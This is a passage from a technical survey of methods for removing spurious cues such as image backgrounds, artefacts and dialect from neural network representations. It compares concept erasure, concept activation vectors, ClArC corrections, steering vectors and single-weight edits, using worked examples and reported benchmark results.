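| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Erasing dialect should lower accuracy somewhat, since the original classifier's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% as dialect became a better guide to sentiment. But accuracy after INLP was 67%, nine points below what the network achieved when dialect gave no help, so INLP must have removed information about sentiment too. When the cue and the class are correlated, a direction that predicts one also partly predicts the other. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) therefore also require the projection to leave the covariance between the representation and the class label unchanged.

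## When erasing the cue also damages the task

In the earlier two-entry example, LEACE removed only the background because the background and the bird were uncorrelated. When the two are spuriously correlated in the training data, their directions overlap, which researchers call entanglement. The network can cause this overlap by mixing the bird and the background in the same entries of the representation. But the correlation in the data is enough to cause it, even if the network stores the two in separate entries.

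### A worked case

Suppose the representation has two entries. The first, z₁, measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and the second, z₂, measures how much water is in the background. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The class label depends only on z₁, and the cue label depends only on z₂. Deleting z₂ would therefore remove the background and leave the bird intact.

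INLP repeatedly trains a classifier to predict the cue, here the background, and deletes the direction that classifier uses. With enough data, the first classifier uses only z₂, because z₁ adds nothing about the background once z₂ is known, so the first deletion removes only z₂. But z₁ still predicts the background, since waterbirds usually appear on water. The second classifier therefore uses z₁, and INLP deletes the information about the bird as well.

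LEACE makes only one deletion, but in a different direction. Its formula depends on c, the covariance between the representation and the cue label. Since z₁ equals 0.8z₂ plus a part unrelated to the background, its covariance with the cue label is 0.8 times that of z₂, and c points along (0.8, 1). The formula then gives

r(z) = (z₁, z₂) − z₂ · (0.8, 1) = (z₁ − 0.8z₂, 0)

In the training data, z₁ − 0.8z₂ is uncorrelated with z₂, so a linear probe cannot use it to predict the background. Its correlation with z₁ is 0.6, so a refitted last layer gives it a positive weight and classifies an image as a waterbird whenever z₁ is greater than 0.8z₂. Water in the background therefore lowers the waterbird score. A duck with z₁ = 1 on a lake with z₂ = 1.5 scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and is classified as a landbird, while the same duck in a forest with z₂ = −1.5 scores 2.2.

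On balanced data, where bird and background are independent, the variance of z₁ − 0.8z₂ is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so

correlation with the core feature = 1/√1.64 = 0.78

correlation with the cue = −0.8/√1.64 = −0.62

The classifier should therefore do well on waterbirds in forests and badly on waterbirds on lakes, the reverse of the usual failure. Holstege and colleagues simulated this case in their paper on Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), adding 18 irrelevant entries and some randomness in the labels. Allowing for that randomness, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 55% in the common groups, where class and cue match, and 92% in the rare ones. The simulation gave almost the same figures. The table shows averages over 100 runs on balanced test data.

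| Method | Common groups | Rare groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 86.0% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| INLP | 54.9% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| RLACE | 57.6% | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| LEACE | 55.6% | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| JSE | 83.5% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

The standard classifier relied only slightly on the cue, because z₁ alone determines the class. Erasing the cue did far more damage than the cue itself had done, lowering worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 54.0% with LEACE and to 48.6% with INLP.

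Holstege and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the two original features from the erased representations, again on balanced data. They found that LEACE had left information about the cue, even though it prevents a linear probe from predicting the cue label on skewed data. This guarantee does not carry over to balanced data because z₁ − 0.8z₂ explains 39% of the variance of z₂ once z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated.

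Trained networks show the same reversal. When the background matched the bird in 90% of the Waterbirds training images, a standard network correctly classified about 95% of the birds in the common groups and 75% in the rare groups. After LEACE was applied and the last layer refitted, accuracy was 70% in the common groups and 93% in the rare ones. On images with the same 90% match and equal numbers of both kinds of bird, overall accuracy would fall from roughly 93% to 72%. LEACE had a similar effect on CelebA and MultiNLI. After Holstege and colleagues applied INLP to Waterbirds, one of their heatmaps showed the network using water as evidence for labelling a waterbird "landbird".

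### How a cue probe comes to use the core feature

In the worked case, INLP's first classifier found the right direction. It may miss that direction in a real network, even one that keeps cue and core features in separate entries. Earlier work that Holstege and colleagues build on proved that this failure can occur with the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1.

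Suppose the cue entries alone predict the cue label perfectly. Let w be the weights of the best probe that uses only those entries, so the training examples closest to its boundary score exactly 1 on the correct side. Now multiply w by a number α slightly below 1, and give the length this saves to some direction e (a vector of length 1) among the core entries:

score = α(w · z_cue) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²) (e · z_core)

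The full weight vector is still as long as w. An example that used to score 1 on the correct side now scores

α + ‖w‖√(1 − α²) β

where β measures how far its core entries lie along e, counted as positive if they point to the correct cue label. Near α = 1 the exchange is very favourable. At α = 0.99 the first term falls by only 0.01, while √(1 − α²) is already 0.14. With ‖w‖ = 1 and β = 0.5, the score rises from 1 to 1.06.

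If β is positive for all the closest examples, a small enough change raises their scores above 1. The other examples already score above 1, and a small enough change keeps them there. The mixed probe therefore has a wider margin than the cue-only probe, so max-margin training will select a mixed probe. When the cue occupies a single entry, the probe uses the core features only if they separate the closest examples by cue label.

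This condition is easy to meet because it concerns only the examples closest to the probe's boundary. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the images, and the boundary of a background probe depends on the ten images with the most ambiguous backgrounds. If matches are independent, there is about a 60% chance that all ten match. The probe can then widen its margin by using features of the birds, even though the background and bird don't match in 5% of all the images.

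Deleting the direction such a probe finds also deletes some of the information about the bird. The same proof applies with the roles of the two features swapped, so fitting a classifier to the class label isn't a safe way to find the core feature's directions either. The proof assumes that the labels are perfectly separable, which is often true when the representation has more entries than there are training examples. Noisy labels or a penalty on the weights can change the result.

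Holstege and colleagues tested for this damage with an experiment modelled on one from the same earlier work. They turned MultiNLI into a task of telling contradictions from other sentence pairs and used "!!" at the end of the second sentence as an artificial cue. They fine-tuned BERT only on pairs without the marks, so it could not learn to associate them with a class, and erasing them should not change its accuracy. They then fitted each erasure method to data in which the marks correlated with the class. All the methods except JSE lowered accuracy on balanced test data, and the loss grew as the correlation became stronger. Since BERT had never learned to rely on the marks, the loss must have come from removing features it needed for the task.

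### Fitting the cue and the class together

JSE tries to prevent this by estimating a direction for the cue and another for the class at the same time. It fits two logistic regressions whose weight vectors must be at right angles:

minimise Σᵢ [ℓ(w_sp · zᵢ + b_sp, aᵢ) + ℓ(w_mt · zᵢ + b_mt, yᵢ)], subject to w_sp · w_mt = 0

Here a is the cue label, y is the class label and ℓ is cross-entropy. Because each feature may occupy several directions, the method repeats the fit in two nested loops:

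1. Fit the pair of regressions.
2. Delete the class direction w_mt and fit the pair again. Continue until no further class direction passes the tests described below, so that little class information is left for the cue regression to use.
3. Take the cue direction w_sp from the last fit and delete it from the original representation.
4. Restore the class directions and look for another cue direction in the same way. Stop when the new one fails the tests.

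JSE removes a direction only if it predicts the cue label better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the class label. INLP applies only the first test. In the worked case, JSE deletes z₂ but stops at z₁, which predicts the background but predicts the class better. The representation therefore keeps the information about the bird.

Each test divides a difference in cross-entropy on validation data by its standard error and uses a 5% significance level. It averages the differences within each of the four groups, then weights the groups equally. Otherwise the common groups would dominate, and a bird direction could look like a good background direction simply because the two labels usually agree. Holstege and colleagues found that a simple average gave worse results on strongly correlated Waterbirds data.

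The comparison between labels can still mislead if one label is much easier to predict. A direction that encodes the bird's shape might predict an easy background label better than a hard species label, so the test would assign it to the background. The user can correct for this with a term, Δ, but Holstege and colleagues normally set it to zero.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on balanced test data when cue and class matched in 90% of the training examples. Each figure is an average over five runs.

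| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI with "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

If the cue and the class were uncorrelated in Waterbirds, accuracy would be between 87.3% and 87.6% in all five rows. Erasure reduced accuracy there only when the two were correlated, and JSE lost almost nothing even at 90% correlation. On CelebA, JSE lost about six points compared with uncorrelated data, far less than the other methods.

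LEACE did better than JSE on MultiNLI, but their average accuracies were almost the same (79.8% and 79.9%). With JSE, the model was 91% accurate on the common groups and 69% accurate on the rare ones, so it still relied on the exclamation marks. With LEACE, these two accuracies were reversed, so the model now treated the marks as evidence against the class they used to support. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT had mixed the cue and the core feature in the representation.

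If that is right, the assumption that the cue and class directions are at right angles failed. A modified simulation tested this assumption by setting the angle between them to 75°. JSE then removed a little of the class direction and left a little of the cue. It did slightly worse than before but still better than the other methods, which now lost class information even when the features were uncorrelated. The test was mild, though, because on uncorrelated data, deleting a direction 75° from the class direction leaves a score that still correlates 0.97 with the original class score, compared with 0.71 at 45°.

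A larger sample improved JSE, which had trouble separating the cue direction from the core-feature direction when examples were few and the correlation was strong. The larger sample made INLP worse, because INLP became more likely to detect that the core feature predicts the cue label.

### Erasing the cue or keeping the bird

JSE preserves the task partly by giving up the guarantee that the background can't be predicted from the edited representation. After it deletes z₂ in the worked case, a probe on the skewed data can still use z₁ to guess the background correctly about three times in four. When waterbirds usually appear on water, any representation that shows the bird clearly also gives information about the background, so making the background unpredictable requires removing some of what identifies the bird.

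It may be a mistake to insist on the guarantee when the concept is a spurious cue. The aim is to stop the classifier from using the background, and a classifier that uses only z₁ meets this aim even if a probe can predict the background from its input. If the concept is private information, such as a person's gender, being able to predict it may itself be harmful, and it may be worth losing some task accuracy to prevent that.

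A developer with both cue and class labels could instead fit LEACE to a sample with equal group sizes. If each feature takes only two values, as in the earlier two-entry example, balancing the groups makes the features uncorrelated, and LEACE deletes only the background. Balancing helps only partly in the worked case, because both entries tend to be further from zero where bird and background match, so z₁ and z₂ still have a correlation of about 0.6. If each label is the sign of its entry, c now points roughly along (0.4, 1), and LEACE leaves z₁ − 0.4z₂. Water still counts against "waterbird", but only half as much as before. The projection's guarantee also no longer holds on skewed data.

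### Keeping the covariance with the class

A later method by Holstege and colleagues retains the linear guarantee and tries to limit the damage in another way. They first called it SPLICE and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as SPLINCE. Let d be the covariance between the representation and the class label. For data with an average of zero, the method looks for the matrix P that solves

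minimise the average of ‖Pz − z‖², subject to Pc = 0 and Pd = d

LEACE has only the first constraint. The second prevents the projection from changing the covariance with the class. Both can hold only if c and d do not point in the same direction. With several cue or class labels, the corresponding sets of directions must not overlap.

In the worked case, d points along (1, 0.8), just 13° from c. The two methods give

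LEACE: (1, 0) · (z₁ − 0.8z₂)

SPLINCE: (1, 0.8) · (z₁ − 0.8z₂)/0.36

Both representations contain the same single number, each multiplied by a different fixed vector. A refitted last layer can therefore make the same predictions from either, and SPLINCE does not prevent the reversal on balanced data.

This holds for any two projections P and Q with the same null space, which is the set of vectors that a projection turns into zero. Applying Q a second time changes nothing, so Q(z − Qz) = 0 and the vector z − Qz is in Q's null space. It is then also in P's null space, which gives

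Pz = P(Qz)

w · Pz = (Pᵀw) · Qz

For any last layer applied to Pz, there is therefore a last layer that computes the same scores from Qz, and vice versa. If the loss has a unique best solution, training leads to the same predictions after either projection. Holstege and colleagues prove this in a theorem that covers SPLINCE, LEACE and, for a cue with two values, Mean Projection. How much linear information about the class survives depends only on which directions the projection deletes, and all three methods delete the same ones.

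The theorem does not apply if the refitted layer has a penalty on its weights, because the same score may require smaller weights after one projection than after the other. To give z₁ − 0.8z₂ a weight of 1 in the worked case, a layer needs a weight vector of length 1 after LEACE but only 0.28 after SPLINCE. The usual squared penalty is therefore about 13 times smaller after SPLINCE, so it does less to suppress what remains of the core feature. The projections can also give different results if the developer keeps the original last layer. Developers often do this with language models because refitting the last layer takes a lot of compute.

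Holstege and colleagues tested the penalised case on two tasks. One was to predict whether a biography in Bias in Bios described a professor, with gender as the cue. The other was to detect toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the cue. They fine-tuned a network on each task, applied the projection and refitted the last layer with a penalty chosen on validation data. SPLINCE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on balanced test data, and its advantage grew as the correlation between cue and class became stronger. They ran one experiment only three times and the other only five.

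For the unchanged last layer, they gave Llama language models the start of a sentence about someone's occupation and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) and keep the effect of facts (a waitress is a woman). The table shows the factor by which the odds rose for each one-unit increase in an occupation's stereotype or fact score.

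| Model | Effect of stereotype: before, LEACE, SPLINCE | Effect of fact: before, LEACE, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.7, 12.1, 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.2, 16.3, 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.0, 7.7, 13.4 |

A value of 1 would mean no effect, so both methods removed most of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE retained more of the factual effect than LEACE on all three models. But it raised that effect well above its original size on the two Llama 2 models and reduced it by about a third on Llama 3. Preserving the covariance with a label evidently does not preserve the model's behaviour.

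The factor 1/0.36 in the worked case helps to explain the increase. In general the factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the cue and the core feature, so it is 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and about 10 at ρ = 0.95. SPLINCE has to amplify whatever remains of the core feature to restore the original covariance. In the worked case, the average squared change to the representation is 4.6 with SPLINCE and 1.6 with LEACE. When Holstege and colleagues removed smiles from the pixels of CelebA portraits and preserved information about glasses, the area around the eyes became darker for people with glasses and lighter for many of those without. The researchers acknowledge that the method can distort representations, that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

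### Separating the features before erasure

If the choice of projection cannot recover the lost information, a developer can try to change the representation before erasing anything. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, start by measuring entanglement. They give each concept a score m, equal to the improvement of a probe's loss over the best constant guess. The interference of concept i with concept j is then the share of j's score that disappears when LEACE erases i:

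interference = 1 − m_j(after erasing i)/m_j(before)

In the worked case, using squared error, a linear probe can recover all of the core feature's variance before erasure and 36% afterwards, so the cue's interference with the core feature is 0.64.

The method then arranges the concepts as peaks in a landscape. A peak's height is the concept's score, and the height of the pass between two peaks reflects their interference. The persistence diagram, a standard tool from topology, summarises the heights at which the peaks join. The developer specifies a target diagram, such as one with a lower pass between class and cue but peaks of the same height, and trains a transformation of the representation to match it. The topology is more useful when there are many concepts, since with one class concept and one cue there is only one pass to lower, and the diagram adds little information beyond the interference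 score.

Pont and Garth tested this on frozen features from ResNet-50 and BERT models that had not been fine-tuned on the task, and reduced the features to 128 dimensions. They compared worst-group accuracy at settings where a linear probe could recover little of the cue (less than 10% on their leakage scale).

| Method | Waterbirds | Bias in Bios | Tweets | Jigsaw comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
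| No erasure | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| SPLINCE | 13.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Separation, then LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| Separation, then SPLINCE | 74.2% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 60.6% |

Without feature separation, LEACE and SPLINCE had identical scores on three datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth, as expected from the theorem about null spaces. Both reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to a quarter of its value without erasure. Separating the features before erasure improved all seven erasure methods that Pont and Garth tried, by an average of 22 points over the four datasets.

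These are the developers' own results from an October 2026 preprint. The trained transformation can learn from the class labels, which LEACE does not use, and JSE was not among the seven methods. A score of 74.5% is also not high for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% with ImageNet features by fitting a new last layer to balanced data, without erasing anything, although they used all 2,048 dimensions. The method may be most useful to someone who needs the cue to be hard to predict as well as unused.

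All the methods so far learn the cue's direction from labelled examples, so the direction also picks up the cue's correlation with the task. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead describe the cue in natural-language prompts. Their method, PRIFT, uses these prompts to create reference points for the cue in representation space. It then removes the deviation associated with the cue from each text's representation, using a projection adapted to that text. PRIFT can use true cue labels where they exist or infer the cue without them.

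A direction based on a description of the cue need not contain the core feature, even when the cue and the core feature occur together in the training data. In the worked case, it might point along (0, 1), whereas LEACE's direction points along (0.8, 1). But a language model may associate the words for the cue with the words for the class, and the prompt would then reintroduce the entanglement. Gao and colleagues report that PRIFT improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by over 20% compared with standard training. LaBonte and colleagues found a gain of about 20 points on the same dataset, with four groups, when they retrained the last layer on group-balanced data.

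## Suppressing an artefact direction inside a trained network

The erasure methods described so far mostly change the representation just before the last layer. A developer can also edit a trained classifier at an earlier layer or change a few of its weights, usually without retraining it. Researchers designed many of these edits for artefacts, which are cues such as watermarks, timestamps or coloured patches that entered the images during collection. An artefact is either present or absent, so a developer can compare a layer's activations (the numbers it computes) on images with and without the artefact.

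### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction v in a layer's activations that points from examples without a concept to examples with it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced CAVs as a way to test what a network responds to. The usual recipe is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of examples and use its weight vector as v. If a is the vector of activations and f(a) is the score of some class, the class's sensitivity to the concept is

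∇ₐf(a) · v

which is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along v.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) showed that this recipe shares a weakness of INLP, since the weights that best detect a concept may point in a different direction from the concept. Suppose an artefact raises only the first of two coordinates, and unrelated variation affects both coordinates with equal variance and a correlation of −0.75. When this variation lowers the first coordinate, it tends to raise the second, so a classifier can cancel part of it by adding some of the second coordinate to the first. The best linear classifier's weights then point along (0.8, 0.6), but pasting the artefact into an image moves the activations along (1, 0).

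Pahde and colleagues therefore proposed a "pattern-based" CAV, computed from a covariance:

v = Cov(a, q) / Var(q)

where q is 1 for examples with the artefact and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between the two average activations, the same direction that Mean Projection deletes. In the example it is (1, 0).

Delzer and Bender explain that either kind of CAV should come from examples of a single class, because across classes the cue label also carries information about the core feature. In the earlier representation, with a bird entry and a background entry that are each +1 or −1, if the two entries match in 95% of the images and the classes are equally common, images with water have an average bird entry of 0.9 and images with land −0.9. The difference of averages over all images is then (1.8, 2), almost as much bird as background. Among waterbirds alone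 it is (0, 2). Other features can still correlate with the cue within a single class, since mallards, for example, might appear on lakes more often than other waterbirds do.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of CAV in ResNet-18 networks. They fitted the CAVs either to ordinary images from the dataset or to pairs of images that differed only in the artefact. They inserted an artefact into images, recorded the change in activations, and computed its cosine similarity with the CAV (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle).

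| Artefact | Fitted to | Classifier weights | Pattern-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box near a computer-generated bird | Ordinary images | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Green box near a computer-generated bird | Pairs | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Light reflection on skin | Ordinary images | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Light reflection on skin | Pairs | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Even a perfect average direction might score below 1, because inserting an artefact changes each image differently. For example, the green box sometimes covered the bird's beak. Pahde and colleagues also found that pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true change at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so they remain the better choice for detection.

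### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used CAVs to correct networks. Their framework, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), has two original versions. The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts an extra layer that computes

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here v has length 1, I is the identity matrix, and z is the average activation of clean examples (those without the artefact). The first term removes the component of a along v, and the second puts the clean average in its place.

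Suppose the first coordinate measures the artefact and the second the core feature, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. An image with the artefact has a = (3, 1), and the clean average is z = (0, 1). With the right direction, v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), so the artefact is gone and the core feature is intact. With the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6) from the classifier weights, the calculation is

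v · (a − z) = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.4

h(a) = (3, 1) − 2.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.08, −0.44)

About a third of the artefact remains, and the core coordinate has changed sign, so a later layer that used only the core feature would now predict the wrong class. A clean image of the other class also moves, from (0, −1) to (0.96, −0.28), which gives it an artefact component it never had and weakens its core feature.

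P-ClArC often needs no further training. If the artefact occurred in only one class, the later layers already classify clean images well, and the projection makes every image resemble a clean one along v. A-ClArC, the augmentative version, instead replaces z with the average of the examples that have the artefact. Every image then appears to contain it, so it no longer distinguishes the classes. At first the network tends to assign all images to the artefact's class, so the developer has to fine-tune the later layers. Delzer and Bender advise freezing the layers before a projection during any fine-tuning, because training them could move the artefact to a direction that the projection misses.

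RR-ClArC ("right reason" ClArC) changes the loss instead of the activations. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) fine-tuned networks for ten passes through the data with the loss

cross-entropy + λ(∇ₐf(a) · v)²

The penalty is the square of the sensitivity defined above, so training with it makes the later layers less sensitive to changes along v. If only a linear layer with weights w follows, the gradient is w, and the penalty pushes w towards a right angle with v. RR-ClArC gave a better trade-off between accuracy on clean images and on images with the artefact than the two projections or a penalty on the use of marked pixels. The pixel penalty worked only for artefacts with a definite place in the image. *From Hope to Safety* also warns that accuracy on clean images can fall, because related core features may share the artefact's direction.

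Correction with a better CAV can still lower accuracy on clean images. Pahde and colleagues pasted timestamps onto 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, trained networks on them, and applied RR-ClArC. With timestamps on every test image, a ResNet-18's accuracy was 54% before correction, 59% after correction with a CAV taken from the weights of a support vector machine, and 73% after correction with a pattern-based CAV. On clean images, the accuracies were 84%, 82% and 76%, respectively. In VGG16, the pattern-based correction reduced the share of the heatmap's relevance that fell on the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%.

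### Correcting only the images that need it

P-ClArC corrects the activations for every image, although most images have no artefact. Bareeva and colleagues proposed a reactive version, R-ClArC, which first runs the network normally, then corrects the activations and repeats the later layers only if a condition is met. The condition can be that the network predicted a class that the artefact supports (a class rule), that a separate classifier detected the artefact (an artefact rule), or that both are true.

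They tested these rules on images of skin lesions with three kinds of artefact: sticking plasters, skin markings and light reflections. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

| Network and test images | Unedited | P-ClArC | Reactive, class rule | Reactive, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
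| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

The reactive rules preserve accuracy on clean images mainly by not editing them. On images with reflections, requiring both rules barely helped ResNet-18, and on VGG16 the projection applied to every image did best, because the rules sometimes fail to trigger a correction that an image needs. Every corrected network was still much less accurate on images with reflections than the unedited network was on clean images.

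P-ClArC damaged EfficientNet even more than its accuracy suggests. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is averaged here over the eight diagnoses, fell from 82.0 to 8.5 on clean images. A classifier that gave every image the most common diagnosis would get the same score.

Bareeva and colleagues found a similar collapse in an experiment with computer-generated birds. They added a green box to a third of the training images of one class and relabelled those images as the other class. P-ClArC raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered it on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. The F1 scores match those of a network that always predicts the first class, which is correct for every test image with a box. With the artefact rule, accuracy was 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. The 97.0% is weak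 evidence of a repair, because the network could reach it by giving the same answer whenever the detector found a box.

The damage came from entanglement, as clean images of the second class also had high activations along the box's direction. Suppressing that direction therefore moved them towards the first class. Correcting more artefacts at once can do more damage. In a ten-class version with ten artefacts, P-ClArC reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%.

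### Rewriting a rule from one example

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, replaced an unwanted concept with a familiar one. They treated a layer as a memory that maps an incoming vector, the key, to an outgoing vector, the value. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the aim is to find a new matrix W′ that maps the key k* of one concept to the value u* of another. With a single key, the update is

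W′ = W + (u* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C summarises how the layer's other keys vary and go together. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly u*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is small if k has little in common with k*. Layers in real networks are nonlinear, so Santurkar and colleagues searched for the best update of this form by optimisation.

Their first test used a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, which sometimes labelled vehicles on snowy roads "snowplow" or "snowmobile". They marked the road in one photograph of a police van and pasted a snow texture over it. The edit used the network's activations for the snow as the key and its activations for the original road as the value. Afterwards, the network did better on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, including fire engines and school buses, which were not in the example.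 Fine-tuning on the same example did not help.

The second test used CLIP, which had labelled household objects "iPod" when someone stuck a piece of paper with that word on them. Editing the network to treat the text as a blank area, again using one example, corrected every error on six test images. Fine-tuning could also correct many of the errors, but it sometimes made the network associate the word with the class of the training example, or lowered accuracy on ordinary iPods. Six images are too few to estimate how reliable the edit is. However, Santurkar and colleagues also found that editing consistently corrected a significant share of failures in a much larger set of artificially altered images.

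Rewriting needs no class labels, but someone has to know which concept causes the errors, mark it in an image and supply a suitable replacement.

### Steering vectors

Researchers often change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed "steering vector" to its activations while it runs, or subtracting one. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) applied this method to transformer-based image and text classifiers. Within one class, it subtracted the average activation of the under-represented group from that of the over-represented group. For landbirds, this gives the average activation for land backgrounds minus that for water backgrounds, which is the same as a pattern-based CAV for the background.

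They describe the correction as subtracting this "bias vector", but their formula is a projection:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where x is the vector to which each layer of the transformer adds its output, and r̂ is the bias vector scaled to length 1. This is P-ClArC with z set to zero. In one version, Gupta and colleagues chose the layer whose vector worked best on validation data and removed that direction throughout the network. In another, they removed a different direction at every layer. The next table shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, using the better of the available class vectors.

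| Dataset | Unedited | One direction | A direction for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.5 / 89.4% | 76.5 / 94.1% | 84.0 / 92.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9% | 64.8 / 94.2% | 62.2 / 93.5% |
| UTKFace | 74.3 / 84.5% | 79.7 / 88.2% | 51.0 / 74.4% |

Removing a direction at every layer gave the largest gain on Waterbirds but seriously harmed performance on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs in which the class is the person's sex and the cue is age. A developer would therefore have to test both versions. The MultiNLI results are unusable because the figures for the unedited model repeat those for CelebA, and one reported worst-group accuracy is higher than the corresponding average, which is impossible if both describe the same groups.

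The method takes little compute because it requires only averages and no training. But computing those averages requires group labels, and the method's best results on Waterbirds and CelebA are below the 91.4% and 88.9% reported for Group DRO.

### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, changed one weight per class in the last layer. To find it, they copied the network, replaced the copy's last layer with one that predicts the cue, and trained only that layer. They then ranked its connections by a score that combines their activations and gradients, favouring connections that matter specifically for the cue. The top connection indicates which weight wⱼ to edit in the original network. The full edit is

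wⱼ → −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

where w is the class's weight vector. This puts the vector (w, −1), which defines the class's scoring plane, at right angles to its old position. The change can be drastic. If wⱼ is 0.5 and the squares of the other weights add up to 1, the new value is −4.

Hakemi and colleagues therefore mix the new value with the old one, in shares of r and 1 − r. In the example, the weight reaches zero at r = 0.11. With a larger r it becomes negative, and the feature counts against the class. That may explain how changing one weight can correct a network in which many entries respond to the background. If three entries rise together over water and each has a weight of 0.5, changing one weight to −1 cancels the other two. The entries still contain the background information, and the cancellation would fail on images where they do not rise together.

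On Waterbirds, the edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2%, slightly above the published figure for Deep Feature Reweighting. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in different surroundings. Hakemi and colleagues say that the method needs no group labels, but they need those labels to choose r, because they check when another group becomes the worst. The copied CelebA network also learned to predict sex from 202,599 images, which is the size of the entire dataset, including its test images. The effect on the result may be small, since they used this network only to choose the weight.

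The edit needed a much larger r on CelebA than on Waterbirds, and Hakemi and colleagues found that sex and hair colour were more intertwined in the network's features than birds and backgrounds were. They saw the same limitation in a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. A single edit could stop it recognising almost any chosen digit, but not 3, possibly because 3 shares features with 8.

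### Choosing the layer

The single-weight edit always applies to the last layer, but the other methods require choosing a layer. Anders and colleagues model the artefact at the layer where its representation is most distinct. Networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts, such as a sticking plaster, in later ones. Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 after the 11th or 12th of its 13 convolutional layers, and Gupta and colleagues got their best single-layer results in the middle-to-late layers.

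Delzer and Bender warn that finding the right layer for P-ClArC may take extensive tuning. Suppressing the artefact at a layer where it is easy to detect may not change the network's prediction, and a developer can check this by tracing the artefact through the network.

P-ClArC also requires a meaningful clean state, such as an image without a watermark. Cues such as sex have no clean state, so Delzer and Bender had to pick one arbitrarily when they applied the method to them. If a developer treats men as clean, the projection gives every portrait the average value for men along v.

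### When the cue is evidence for another class

Horse photographs often include the striped poles of a show-jumping course, so a network may treat stripes as evidence for "horse". The network also uses stripes to tell a zebra from a horse, and Bareeva and colleagues use this case to show why suppressing a direction for every image can be harmful. With the class rule, R-ClArC suppresses the stripe direction only after the network has predicted "horse". RR-ClArC can make a similar exception by leaving "zebra" out of its penalty.

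The snow edit maps snow to road in every image, including photographs of skis, for which snow is reasonable evidence. Santurkar and colleagues checked the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow and found that accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct predictions. The overall drop is small, but it could be larger in a class that depends heavily on snow.

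## Removing named features: sparse autoencoders, attention heads and concept layers

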